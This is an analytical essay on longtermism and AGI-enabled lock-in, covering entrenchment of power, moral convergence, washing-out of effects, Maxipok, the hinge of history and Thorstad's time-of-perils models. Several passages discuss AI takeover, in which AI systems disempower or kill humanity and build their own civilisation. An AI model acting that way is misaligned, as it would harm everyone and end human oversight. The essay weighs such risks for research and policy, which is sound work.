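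Even without an ideology, a ruler might try to make his power permanent out of self-interest, especially if he were ageless and had AI advisers who could tell him exactly how to keep it. Fear of rivals could lead better people to do the same. Power helps people protect whatever they value, and a committed democrat might think it reckless to leave any chance that fascists would one day take over. Perhaps this motive worries MacAskill's critics less than it should because it requires no cruelty or greed.

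Attempts to entrench power often fail. Mary I burned Protestants to restore Catholicism in England, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. Some rulers also give power up. George Washington declined to seek a third term in 1796, and the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan gave way to democracy in the late twentieth century. But Kulveit and colleagues attribute such democratic transitions partly to the state's need for educated citizens, and AI could remove that need.

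Other countries can also stop a power that tries to dominate them, as a coalition did when it defeated Napoleon. The closest precedent for a lead in AI may be the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States did not use the monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union or to stop the Soviet bomb program. But American leaders had few bombs and no simple way to govern a defeated rival, while leaders with advanced AI might have enough weapons to win and AI systems to govern afterward.

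Even if most leaders show restraint, a single successful attempt at entrenchment may be enough to make power permanent. If each of ten successive leaders of a dominant country had a 20% chance of making the country's dominance permanent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 89%. MacAskill expects would-be world dictators to be unusually likely to have traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Washington's example is therefore more reassuring about institutions that select for restraint than about rulers who take power by force. The history makes it likely that some leaders would try to entrench themselves, but it is a much weaker guide to how often they would succeed with AI.

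### The American founders as a test case

MacAskill thinks that lock-in escape velocity may have begun with the US founders, and that AGI could make their liberal values permanent if the US wins the race to superintelligence. This fits the general pattern, because one generation's institutions helped the next generation's survive.

However, the history of the US Constitution does not show the steady fall in risk that the arithmetic requires. The Civil War nearly split the country more than seventy years after the founders wrote the Constitution. The founders also could not secure each new period themselves, and depended on later generations to keep choosing their values and to change them. The original Constitution protected slavery, so any version that an AGI enforced would owe a great deal to the people who abolished slavery.

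The American founders are also an example chosen in hindsight. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, and nobody cites the people who wrote the first one as a possible influence on the distant future. Even now, the founders' influence would become permanent only if the United States won the race to AGI, its leaders chose to have AGI enforce the country's institutions, and they kept the liberal parts of those institutions. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight. That would be an extraordinary legacy for eighteenth-century politicians, but they could not have predicted it.

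## Whether different beginnings would lead to the same future

Even if AGI made the American founders' values permanent, the founders would have changed the distant future only if history would have ended differently without them. There are serious reasons to think that history might reach the same stable end state whatever choices people make early on. Competition could favour the same kind of society whoever starts out ahead. Technology could determine how people live, or long reflection could bring everyone to the same values. Even if many end states are possible, the effects of early choices might fade or be impossible to predict.

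### What competition favours

*The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which uncontrolled evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. In one, digital people hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because this makes them more productive, until nobody conscious is left. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls the general problem "value erosion". In a 2020 essay on AI governance, he pointed out that developers in a close race cut corners on safety, and that the same pressure applies to anything else that lowers a competitor's performance, such as privacy or equality.

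If competition lasts long enough, a small advantage matters far more than the starting point. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one gains 0.1% on the other every year because it spends nothing on leisure. After a thousand years it holds 73% of their combined resources, and after ten thousand years 99.995%. If it had started with only 1%, it would still hold 99.5% after ten thousand years.

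But after the first century, the group that began with half would still have only about 52%. A dominant institution that arose in that century could end the competition before it had changed much. Bostrom himself concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a global policy that changes which traits help future beings to multiply. A world authority might heavily tax firms run by programs that have no conscious experience. Rivals could also suspend their competition, either by treaty or because neither could take the other's territory. They might have to act quickly, since AI systems that copy themselves in minutes could evolve much faster than people do. If early coordination can decide whether evolution continues, the evolutionary argument doesn't show that early choices have no lasting effect.

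Competition may also favour patience more than any particular goal. People who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save and invest more, so they should own a growing share of the world over time. Some altruists are patient in this way, but so is a ruler who wants to build monuments to himself in every galaxy. The two would behave alike while they competed for resources, but very differently once the competition ended and they began to spend what they had built up.

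### What technology settles

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that, to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They think people can delay a very useful technology but can't prevent it.

Their first kind of evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain seem to have first run their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876.

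They also compare civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, currency, the concept of zero, monarchs, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes.

Barnett and colleagues address two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did much the same job, whereas nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. They expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand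 rooms, so firms that fully automate should outcompete those that only use AI to assist their workers.

This evidence is somewhat selective, because a list of things people invented twice leaves out inventions that nobody developed. Heron's steam engine led to no ancient industry, and people in ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines but not on carts. Still, the case is fairly strong for technologies that bring large and immediate advantages, as AI probably does.

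The case for convergence is much weaker when it comes to who controls a technology and under what rules. Perhaps the Aztecs would eventually have developed steel and guns, but it mattered enormously that the Spanish had them first. Mexico's main language and religion have been different ever since the Spanish overthrew the Aztecs. North and South Korea have had access to much the same inventions since the 1940s, yet their governments are very different.

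Simultaneous invention can make it more a matter of chance who wins. Bell and Gray both filed for the telephone on the same day, Bell fifth in line and Gray thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. If several laboratories are about to build AGI, none of them can prevent it, but a small accident could determine which builds it first. Technological determinism can therefore be largely right about inventions without determining which constitution an AGI enforces.

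### Whether reflection would bring people together

The more hopeful version of the idea is that people would converge on good values if they thought for long enough. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, work out what makes the future good and want to bring it about. If so, even a world dictator might eventually produce an excellent future. A surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this.

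People everywhere already value health, wealth and freedom, and over the past few centuries many societies have turned against slavery and towards democracy. AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning. They could also let each person run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each equivalent to millions of years of thought.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think these facts support convergence only weakly. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreement on them may hide disagreement about what they are for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter would both cure malaria. With enough technology, the first might create beings in constant, featureless bliss, which the second might consider nearly worthless. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres,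 but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done so little moral reflection that people may agree now only because their views have not yet had much chance to diverge.

Past convergence may also have had causes that will not last. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If Germany had won the Second World War, the world might have converged on something much worse. We are also poor judges of whether values have improved, because we judge by the values we inherited.

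Even real progress might not reach beings that can't demand rights for themselves. Many groups won their rights by protesting and striking, but the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do either. Designers could also make digital servants that never complain, however people treat them.

Greater wealth would not necessarily make people altruistic either. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income, even though more houses would be of little use to them. Future technology would also give people new ways to spend unlimited amounts on themselves, such as buying thousands of extra years of life. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that values could lock in, but doubt that concern for the long-term future will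 be one of those values while people remain so partial to themselves and those close to them.

The main argument against convergence is that it faces obstacles whether or not moral truths depend on what people think. If they don't, they might be very strange by present standards, as facts in physics often are, and people might learn them without caring, or avoid learning them for fear of what they would have to do. If morality instead depends on each person's own ideals, people would have less trouble acting on their conclusions but less reason to reach the same ones. Even two people who wanted as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences count as happiness and which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently. Shared human nature doesn't seem precise enough to settle such questions.

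This argument is persuasive against complete convergence. It relies on the premise that only a very narrow range of futures is nearly ideal, so even slight disagreements would lose most of the possible value. Someone who thinks many different futures would be about equally good needs much less agreement to expect a good outcome.

### Trade between people who disagree

People with different values could all get most of what they want. Suppose most people want a comfortable human civilisation, while a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly the best future it could imagine. Forethought thinks that if only a small share of possible futures are very good, this kind of bargain is the most likely way to reach one.

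Groups can also share the same resources. People who value pleasure and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. AI could make such bargains easier by finding deals nobody had thought of and enforcing them.

Trade works less well between groups that each want as much as possible of something different. A group that wants to fill the universe with worship of one god gains little from a deal with worshippers of another, even though the two may seem to have a lot in common. Either group might gain more by trading with environmentalists. If people who hold the correct moral view also always want more, their share of resources before trading begins matters a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, roughly one in a hundred of the people whose wants grow without limit would be altruistic.

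Threats are a more serious danger. A group that does not care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless another group paid it. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. The people with the best values might also be the least willing to make threats, and so lose most of their resources to extortion.

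Even if people can trade, different beginnings can lead to different futures, because what people get from a bargain depends on how much power they bring to it and what happens if talks fail. Under majority rule, most people could ban something that a minority valued highly, even if allowing it would do them almost no harm. If a dictator has already taken over, many moral views may have nobody to bargain for them. Timing also matters, because while people are still fairly poor, a minority with cosmic ambitions could win the majority's consent by offering them comfortable lives. Once everyone is extremely rich, that offer will be worth little to them.

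### Effects that fade

The objection that effects wash out does not assume that different beginnings lead to the same future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney developed one version of it as a challenge to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects on the very distant future. He explains that making just institutions more likely a century from now may hardly change the chance that institutions are just in a million years, because so much else will happen in between.

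To improve the future, people need effects that both last and matter. Tarsney, like Garfinkel, finds few past cases in which anyone foresaw such effects. A lasting effect is easy to produce if it doesn't have to matter. For example, someone who shines a laser pointer at the sky can be fairly sure that, a billion years from now, there will be light somewhere that would otherwise have had none.

For an effect to fade, though, something has to counteract it. If a society's values change in random steps that are as likely to make them better as worse, improving them by one step now improves their expected position by one step at every later date. If instead some force pulls values back towards a fixed point, removing 1% of the remaining effect each year, less than 0.005% of the effect will be left after a thousand years.

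The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is vitamin A supplements for people in poor countries, which save a life for about $3,000. Tarsney counts each life saved as 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life in full health), so the money buys 10,000 QALYs. The second is research to prevent a pandemic that might end civilisation. Tarsney assumes that this raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years by only one in 50 trillion. He gets this figure by treating $1 million as two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in that time, and assuming that all of that work together could change the chance of survival by one percentage point.

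Later events could cancel the benefit of the research. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* calls them "exogenous nullifying events" and describes two types. A negative one might be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the research had saved. A positive one would bring about a civilisation anyway, for instance if another intelligent species evolved after humans died out. In Tarsney's model, such events arrive at a constant rate r per year, so the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the research is then

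p × the sum, over all future years t, of v(t) × e^(−rt)

where p is the change in the probability of survival and v(t) is the value of civilisation in year t.

The result depends heavily on how v(t) grows. Suppose ten billion people live on Earth forever and each has one QALY a year. The research then gains 0.0002 expected QALYs a year, so the difference has to last about 50 million years on average for the research to beat the vitamins. The rate r would have to be below one in 50 million per year.

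In Tarsney's other version, people spread to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars they have reached grows with the cube of time. The research then has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 per year. At that rate, there is an even chance that a nullifying event comes within about 5,100 years, so effects need not last anywhere near a million years. The expected value is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r multiplies it by about sixteen.

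Because of this steep relationship, even a small chance of persistence can dominate the calculation. Suppose someone is 99% sure that r is so high that the research is worthless, but gives a 1% chance to a rate ten times lower than the break-even figure. At that lower rate, the research would be worth about 10,000 times as much as the vitamins, so with only a 1% chance of that rate, its expected value is still about a hundred times theirs. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we maximise expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and many people think acting on those is fanatical.

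A constant r also poorly describes a world in which lock-in is possible. For someone trying to improve institutions, it would be a nullifying event if a rival won and locked in a different constitution. The rate of such events might be high during the struggle for power and very low afterwards. If so, most efforts to shape institutions would be undone, but the effects of the few that survived until lock-in could last a very long time.

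### Effects that nobody can judge

Even when effects last, we may be unable to tell whether they are good or bad, a problem the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping an old man across a road might delay a driver and change which child the driver later conceives, and that child might become a tyrant or a great doctor. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so the possibilities cancel in expectation.

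In harder cases, there are specific reasons on both sides that do not cancel out, and there is no good way to tell which are stronger. For example, helping a democracy win the race to AGI might preserve liberal values, but it might also speed up the race and cause a disaster. Greater persistence makes this problem worse, because the effects of a mistake would last as long as those of a success.

People who think that effects wash out often make an exception for extinction, arguing that it is permanent and that some civilisation is better than none. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill replies that even this exception usually depends on how our civilisation compares with those that might replace it. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no species on Earth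 did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction might be worth only a quarter as much as it seems.

MacAskill's reply is stronger in the case of AI takeover. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Someone who thinks takeover would be bad for the distant future must therefore judge that civilisation to be worse than one run by humans. If we can make that comparison, he sees no strong reason to think we can't also compare a future under American hegemony with one under Chinese hegemony.

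A sceptic could answer that human futures resemble one another much more than they resemble AI futures. This is true only if humans converge on similar values while AI systems do not. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this, because shared human preferences seem too vague to lead people to exactly the same values, and anything strong enough to do so, such as a moral truth supported by very good arguments, might well persuade AI systems too. The sceptic could also accept the conclusion and oppose AI takeover only for the sake of people alive now and their children. MacAskill's reply shows that a common position is inconsistent, but it does not show that anyone can tell which hegemon would be better.

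### Acting when the outcome may already be settled

Nobody can be sure whether competition, technology or moral truth has already determined how the future will go. In Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato examine how much this uncertainty should matter. They imagine running history many times from a start that looks just like the present. Among the runs in which civilisation survives, some fraction, p, achieves most of the value it could. We don't know p, and if it is very close to 0 or 1, our efforts will probably change little.

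The model assumes that a given effort always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. If it multiplies them by 1.1, a 50% chance becomes 52.4%, but a 1% chance becomes only 1.1%. The table shows four sets of beliefs, all with an average chance of success of 10%.

| Belief about the true chance | Expected gain from the effort |
|---|---|
| It is certainly 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 80% likely to be 1%, 20% likely to be 46% | 0.55 points |
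| 90% likely to be 1%, 10% likely to be 91% | 0.16 points |
| 90% likely to be 0%, 10% likely to be 100% | None |

The expected gain from a small effort is proportional to m(1 − m) − V, where m is the average chance of success and V is the variance of our beliefs about p. The formula gives 0.09 in the first row, where V is zero, and zero in the last row, where V is 0.09.

Moorhouse's best guess is that p is probably close to zero, with perhaps a 10% chance that it lies between 0.1 and 0.95. On these numbers, uncertainty about p cuts the expected effect of work on better futures by about 60%. The same reasoning applies to work on survival, but he thinks the cut is smaller there, partly because near misses with nuclear weapons are some evidence that survival is not guaranteed. Overall, accounting for this uncertainty makes work on survival about twice as attractive relative to work on better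 futures as it was before.

The weakest assumption is that effort changes the odds by the same amount whatever the true chance is. If the future is hopeless because one government already has unbreakable control, a campaign might not change the odds at all. Moorhouse is cautious about the whole framework for reasons like this, and says he is struck by how small the penalty is. A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about persistence, since doubling the yearly rate in Tarsney's model of space settlement changes the value of an effort sixteenfold.

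## How lock-in changes what is at stake

An action can improve the long-run future by making an existential catastrophe less likely, or by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. MacAskill and Assadi separate these effects with a formula. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The letter x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which someone simply wastes the same time or money. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the gain from the action is

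(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

They call (Px − Pb)Kb the action's existential impact, because it comes from a change in the chance of catastrophe. They call Px(Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact, because it comes from a change in how good the surviving future is.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. Governments could respond by forming a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian rule, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If Kb is 1, the gain is

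(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Forming the government therefore lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95, even though it removes the risk of extinction. The numbers are invented, and forming the government would instead raise the expected value if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

The answer also depends on lock-in. Suppose civilisation lasts a million years and the government falls after the first thousand, with no lasting effects. The 5% loss applies to only a thousandth of the future, so it lowers the total by 0.005%. Forming the government would gain almost 0.01, so it would clearly be the right choice.

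### Maxipok and the two-cluster premise

Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule does not account for trajectory impact, so it recommends the world government even when the loss is permanent.

Ignoring trajectory impact would be harmless if nothing we did could change K very much. MacAskill and Assadi describe a premise that would guarantee this, which they call Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other extremely valuable, and that no action can produce a future outside them. Every future that avoids catastrophe would then be worth about the same, and only the chance of avoiding it would matter. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

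Dichotomy looks doubtful at first, because a permanent dictator might want the best possible world, the worst, or anything in between. One defence is that good societies keep improving, so a civilisation that could achieve 1% of the possible value might always go on to achieve 90%. This could happen through moral convergence or because people became very rich.

Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what he spends on himself and y is what he spends on doing good. If f levels off while g rises in a straight line, he will eventually put every extra dollar into doing good. For example, if f is the natural logarithm of x and g is y ÷ 1,000, he spends $1,000 on himself and the rest on doing good. If he has a million dollars, he gives away 99.9% of it, despite caring only weakly about others.

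MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires never level off. A person might want to collect as many galaxies as possible. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Those who spend their fortunes on moral goals may also have the wrong goals, such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

Another defence is that value has a ceiling, and most surviving civilisations will come close to it. The value of an outcome would be f(total wellbeing), where f always rises but never passes a certain limit, as tanh never passes 1. Using tanh, if a happy world of a hundred billion people has a total wellbeing of 2, its value is 0.96, and a world ten times as large could add at most 0.04. MacAskill and Assadi have some sympathy for this idea. They would not exchange the world of a hundred billion for a 0.1% chance of an even better one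 and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

But the ceiling would have to fall within a certain range. If it were very high, most futures would fall far short of it, and if it were very low, the world might already be near it and have little to gain from surviving. A ceiling would also make our priorities depend on how many happy aliens exist elsewhere, since their happiness would already count toward it.

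The worst problem with a ceiling on how good the future can be is that there seems to be no matching limit on how bad suffering can make it. A hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so the worst future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation, and the ceiling would then support almost the opposite of Maxipok.

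Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all the other uses people are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a best product, "valorium", that is more than a thousand times as valuable as the alternatives. A civilisation would then either fill the universe with it or achieve almost nothing by comparison.

The evidence for such large differences is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. And ten guaranteed years as good as the best moments of one's life seem at least as good as a 0.1% chance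 of ten years of the best possible experience. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, partly because humans did not evolve to be happy, and other beings might be capable of far more happiness.

Even if valorium exists, different groups may share the universe. If the groups that produce it own 30% of the star systems, the future will achieve about 30% of its potential. Raising their share to 31% would make the future better without preventing any catastrophe. This argument works best if there are only a few large groups. If millions of groups with varied values divided up space, the average across them would vary less between possible futures and be harder to shift.

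Uncertainty about Dichotomy weakens Maxipok too. If Dichotomy is true, the world government can't reduce the value of the future by 5%, so forming it gains 0.01. If Dichotomy is false, forming it loses 0.04. So a person would have to be more than 80% sure of Dichotomy to support the government. This assumes that a good future is worth the same in either case. If it were worth ten times as much under Dichotomy, being 29% sure would be enough. MacAskill and Assadi distrust such adjustments because they give the most weight to whichever theory implies the highest stakes.

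A more moderate defence gives up strict Dichotomy. One critic of MacAskill and Assadi's paper suggests that most lock-ins with predictable bad effects would leave civilisation with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had, which would make them existential catastrophes. MacAskill and Assadi classify an unending global totalitarian regime this way, so a follower of Maxipok would already be trying to prevent it. The critic adds that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and that a single case where it fails is not enough reason to abandon it without another rule that works better in practice. Rival governments might also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should last.

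The critic is right about the largest lock-ins. One that destroyed 95% of the future's value would lower P if we called it a catastrophe and K if we didn't, but the expected loss would be about the same either way. The dispute is therefore mainly about moderate lock-ins, such as a world government that reduces the future's value by 5% or a somewhat unfair division of space, and nobody has shown how common those would be.

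### How much this century might settle

In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their average, so he is estimating how much of today's uncertainty about the distant future this century will remove. He thinks most of the fall will come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

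Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with equal chances. The variance of its value is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and a fall of a third would bring it to about 0.167. This would happen if events by 2100 moved the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%. The variance would also fall by a third on average if events by 2100 had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome and otherwise left the odds unchanged.

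The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation. It depends first on AGI arriving this century. In 2025, MacAskill cited Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He also thinks that explosive technological and industrial growth is more likely than not to follow, and expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others. He expects people with power to try to keep it, and thinks a short hold on power could become permanent. If rivals stay evenly matched or rulers keep losing power, much less will be settled this century.

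Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how much anyone can improve the outcome. If world leaders chose a permanent constitution by tossing a coin, the toss would remove a great deal of uncertainty about the future, but nobody could influence the result.

### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) turned this into a claim about when an altruist should spend money. MacAskill defined the influentialness of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. Money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so someone who cares about the distant future has a strong reason to save unless present opportunities are exceptionally good.

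MacAskill tested the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to settle the stars. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. With only a hundred trillion people, the chance is still one in a hundred million. To raise that chance to one in ten, we would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. He estimates that this ratio is about three for a well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance, and the arguments for lock-in are much less formal than a trial.

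He also thinks the claim should make us suspicious of our own reasoning. People who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history have probably made a mistake, just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order probably wasn't shuffled. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals, calling it "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

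He also argues that influentialness has been rising. An educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to leave his money to us, because he knew of almost none of the threats to human survival, probably thought witches could summon storms, and might have seen slavery as natural. If knowledge keeps growing, our descendants should likewise be able to use resources better than we can.

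MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Everyone still lives on one planet, so a single group can affect all of civilisation. The economy is also growing much too fast to continue at this rate indefinitely. If it grew at 2% a year for ten thousand years, it would have to produce 10^19 times the world's current output for every atom in the galaxy. While growth is this fast, people move quickly through possible inventions and are more likely to reach a decisive one. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but finds no strong reason to think that they are alive today.

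Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this version of the claim assumes away Parfit's worry, because preventing extinction would not be urgent if we knew that trillions of people would follow us. Mogensen would say only that the expected number of future people is enormous, which is compatible with early extinction.

If N is the future population in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential people is the average value of 1/N. This can be far higher than 1 divided by the average value of N, because small populations have a large effect on the average of 1/N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the average of 1/N is at least 0.1 ÷ 7,700, or about one in 77,000. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. It is still small, mostly because few of the people alive today could be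 among the top million even if nobody came after them, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that this generation is unusually influential.

Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, yet seems to count changing a society's values through religious institutions as direct spending. A donor needs to compare the benefits of spending and investing at the same date. If the two have risen together since 1600, the upward trend is no reason to save.

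MacAskill's later estimate is hard to reconcile with his 2020 conclusion. In a future that lasts a million years, the average century can remove only 0.01% of the original variance, so a century that removed a third of it would be more than three thousand times as decisive as average. By the standard he set in 2020, this claim would need extraordinarily strong evidence. His arguments about AGI may meet that standard, but they are informal and concern technology that doesn't yet exist.

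### If the danger does not pass

Many people who consider this time decisive think that humanity is living through a short "time of perils", after which the risk of extinction will become very low. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that without such a drop, reducing existential risk is much less valuable than its supporters claim. In his simplest model, every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

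v(1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f gains f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever r is. Halving a 20% risk therefore gains half a century's worth of value, and so does halving a 2% risk. Halving the higher risk prevents a larger chance of catastrophe, but the future it protects is expected to be shorter, and these effects cancel exactly.

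In the same model, the value of a better lock-in is also limited. If the risk stays at 20% per century, making every later century 1% better adds only 4% of the value of one century.

The results change if the danger soon passes. The table gives Thorstad's figures for an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The gains are in centuries' worth of value.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
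|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If the danger lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

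Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a steep drop in risk unpersuasive. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad replies that even if a country with 5% of the world's people started to act for everyone, it would have only twenty times as many people to protect, and risk would need to fall by a much larger factor. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, just as they may spend more on reducing pollution. Thorstad answers that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can add to them. For example, a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer one towards it.

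Background risk can change practical conclusions. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. With their highest figures for biological risk, the programme costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. If humanity also faces a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme can reduce the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. By comparison, good global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

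In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control the risks. This authority would resemble the dominant institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. If feasible, such an institution could reduce risk enough to make survival enormously valuable again. But it might also fix the values that people live under, so how good survival would be depends on who built the institution and for what purpose. Anyone pursuing safety this way would therefore also have to consider what kind of order the institution would create.

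### Whether short timelines give more leverage

People who expect AGI very soon often think their work matters most if AGI does come soon, because few others are prepared and the risk of AI takeover is higher. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought labels a rough research note, argues that this reasoning leaves out how good the future would be if humans kept control. It compares three scenarios, in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

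Forethought estimates that, without a takeover, the future would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very early and sudden change makes it more likely that a few people will seize most of the power. By its estimate, the future would also be worth 55–90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, mainly because it expects China and other authoritarian countries to have more influence by 2045. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

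The best time to act also depends on what someone has to offer. Experienced researchers who can start at once may well reduce risk more if timelines are short. Donors may do better if timelines are somewhat longer, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. Forethought thinks that efforts to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover probably have the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away, since humans are then more likely to stay in control and benefit from those efforts.

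These figures do not account for how likely each scenario is, so anyone using them would have to multiply each one by the probability of its scenario. The low value of the 2045 scenario depends on the judgement that Chinese influence would make the distant future worse. A reader who doubts that anyone can foresee such effects has little reason to accept that judgement.

### When several disputed steps must all hold

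An attempt to improve a lock-in will help only if several disputed claims are all true. The table multiplies the probabilities that three imaginary readers assign to these claims. The figures are illustrative, and each assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Step | Favourable reader | Middle reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives this century | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| AGI makes it feasible for an order to last millions of years | 80% | 60% | 20% |
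| Somebody sets up such an order, and it survives | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| People can still influence which order it is | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| They can tell which order would be better (net of mistakes) | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| **All five** | **25%** | **5%** | **0.04%** |

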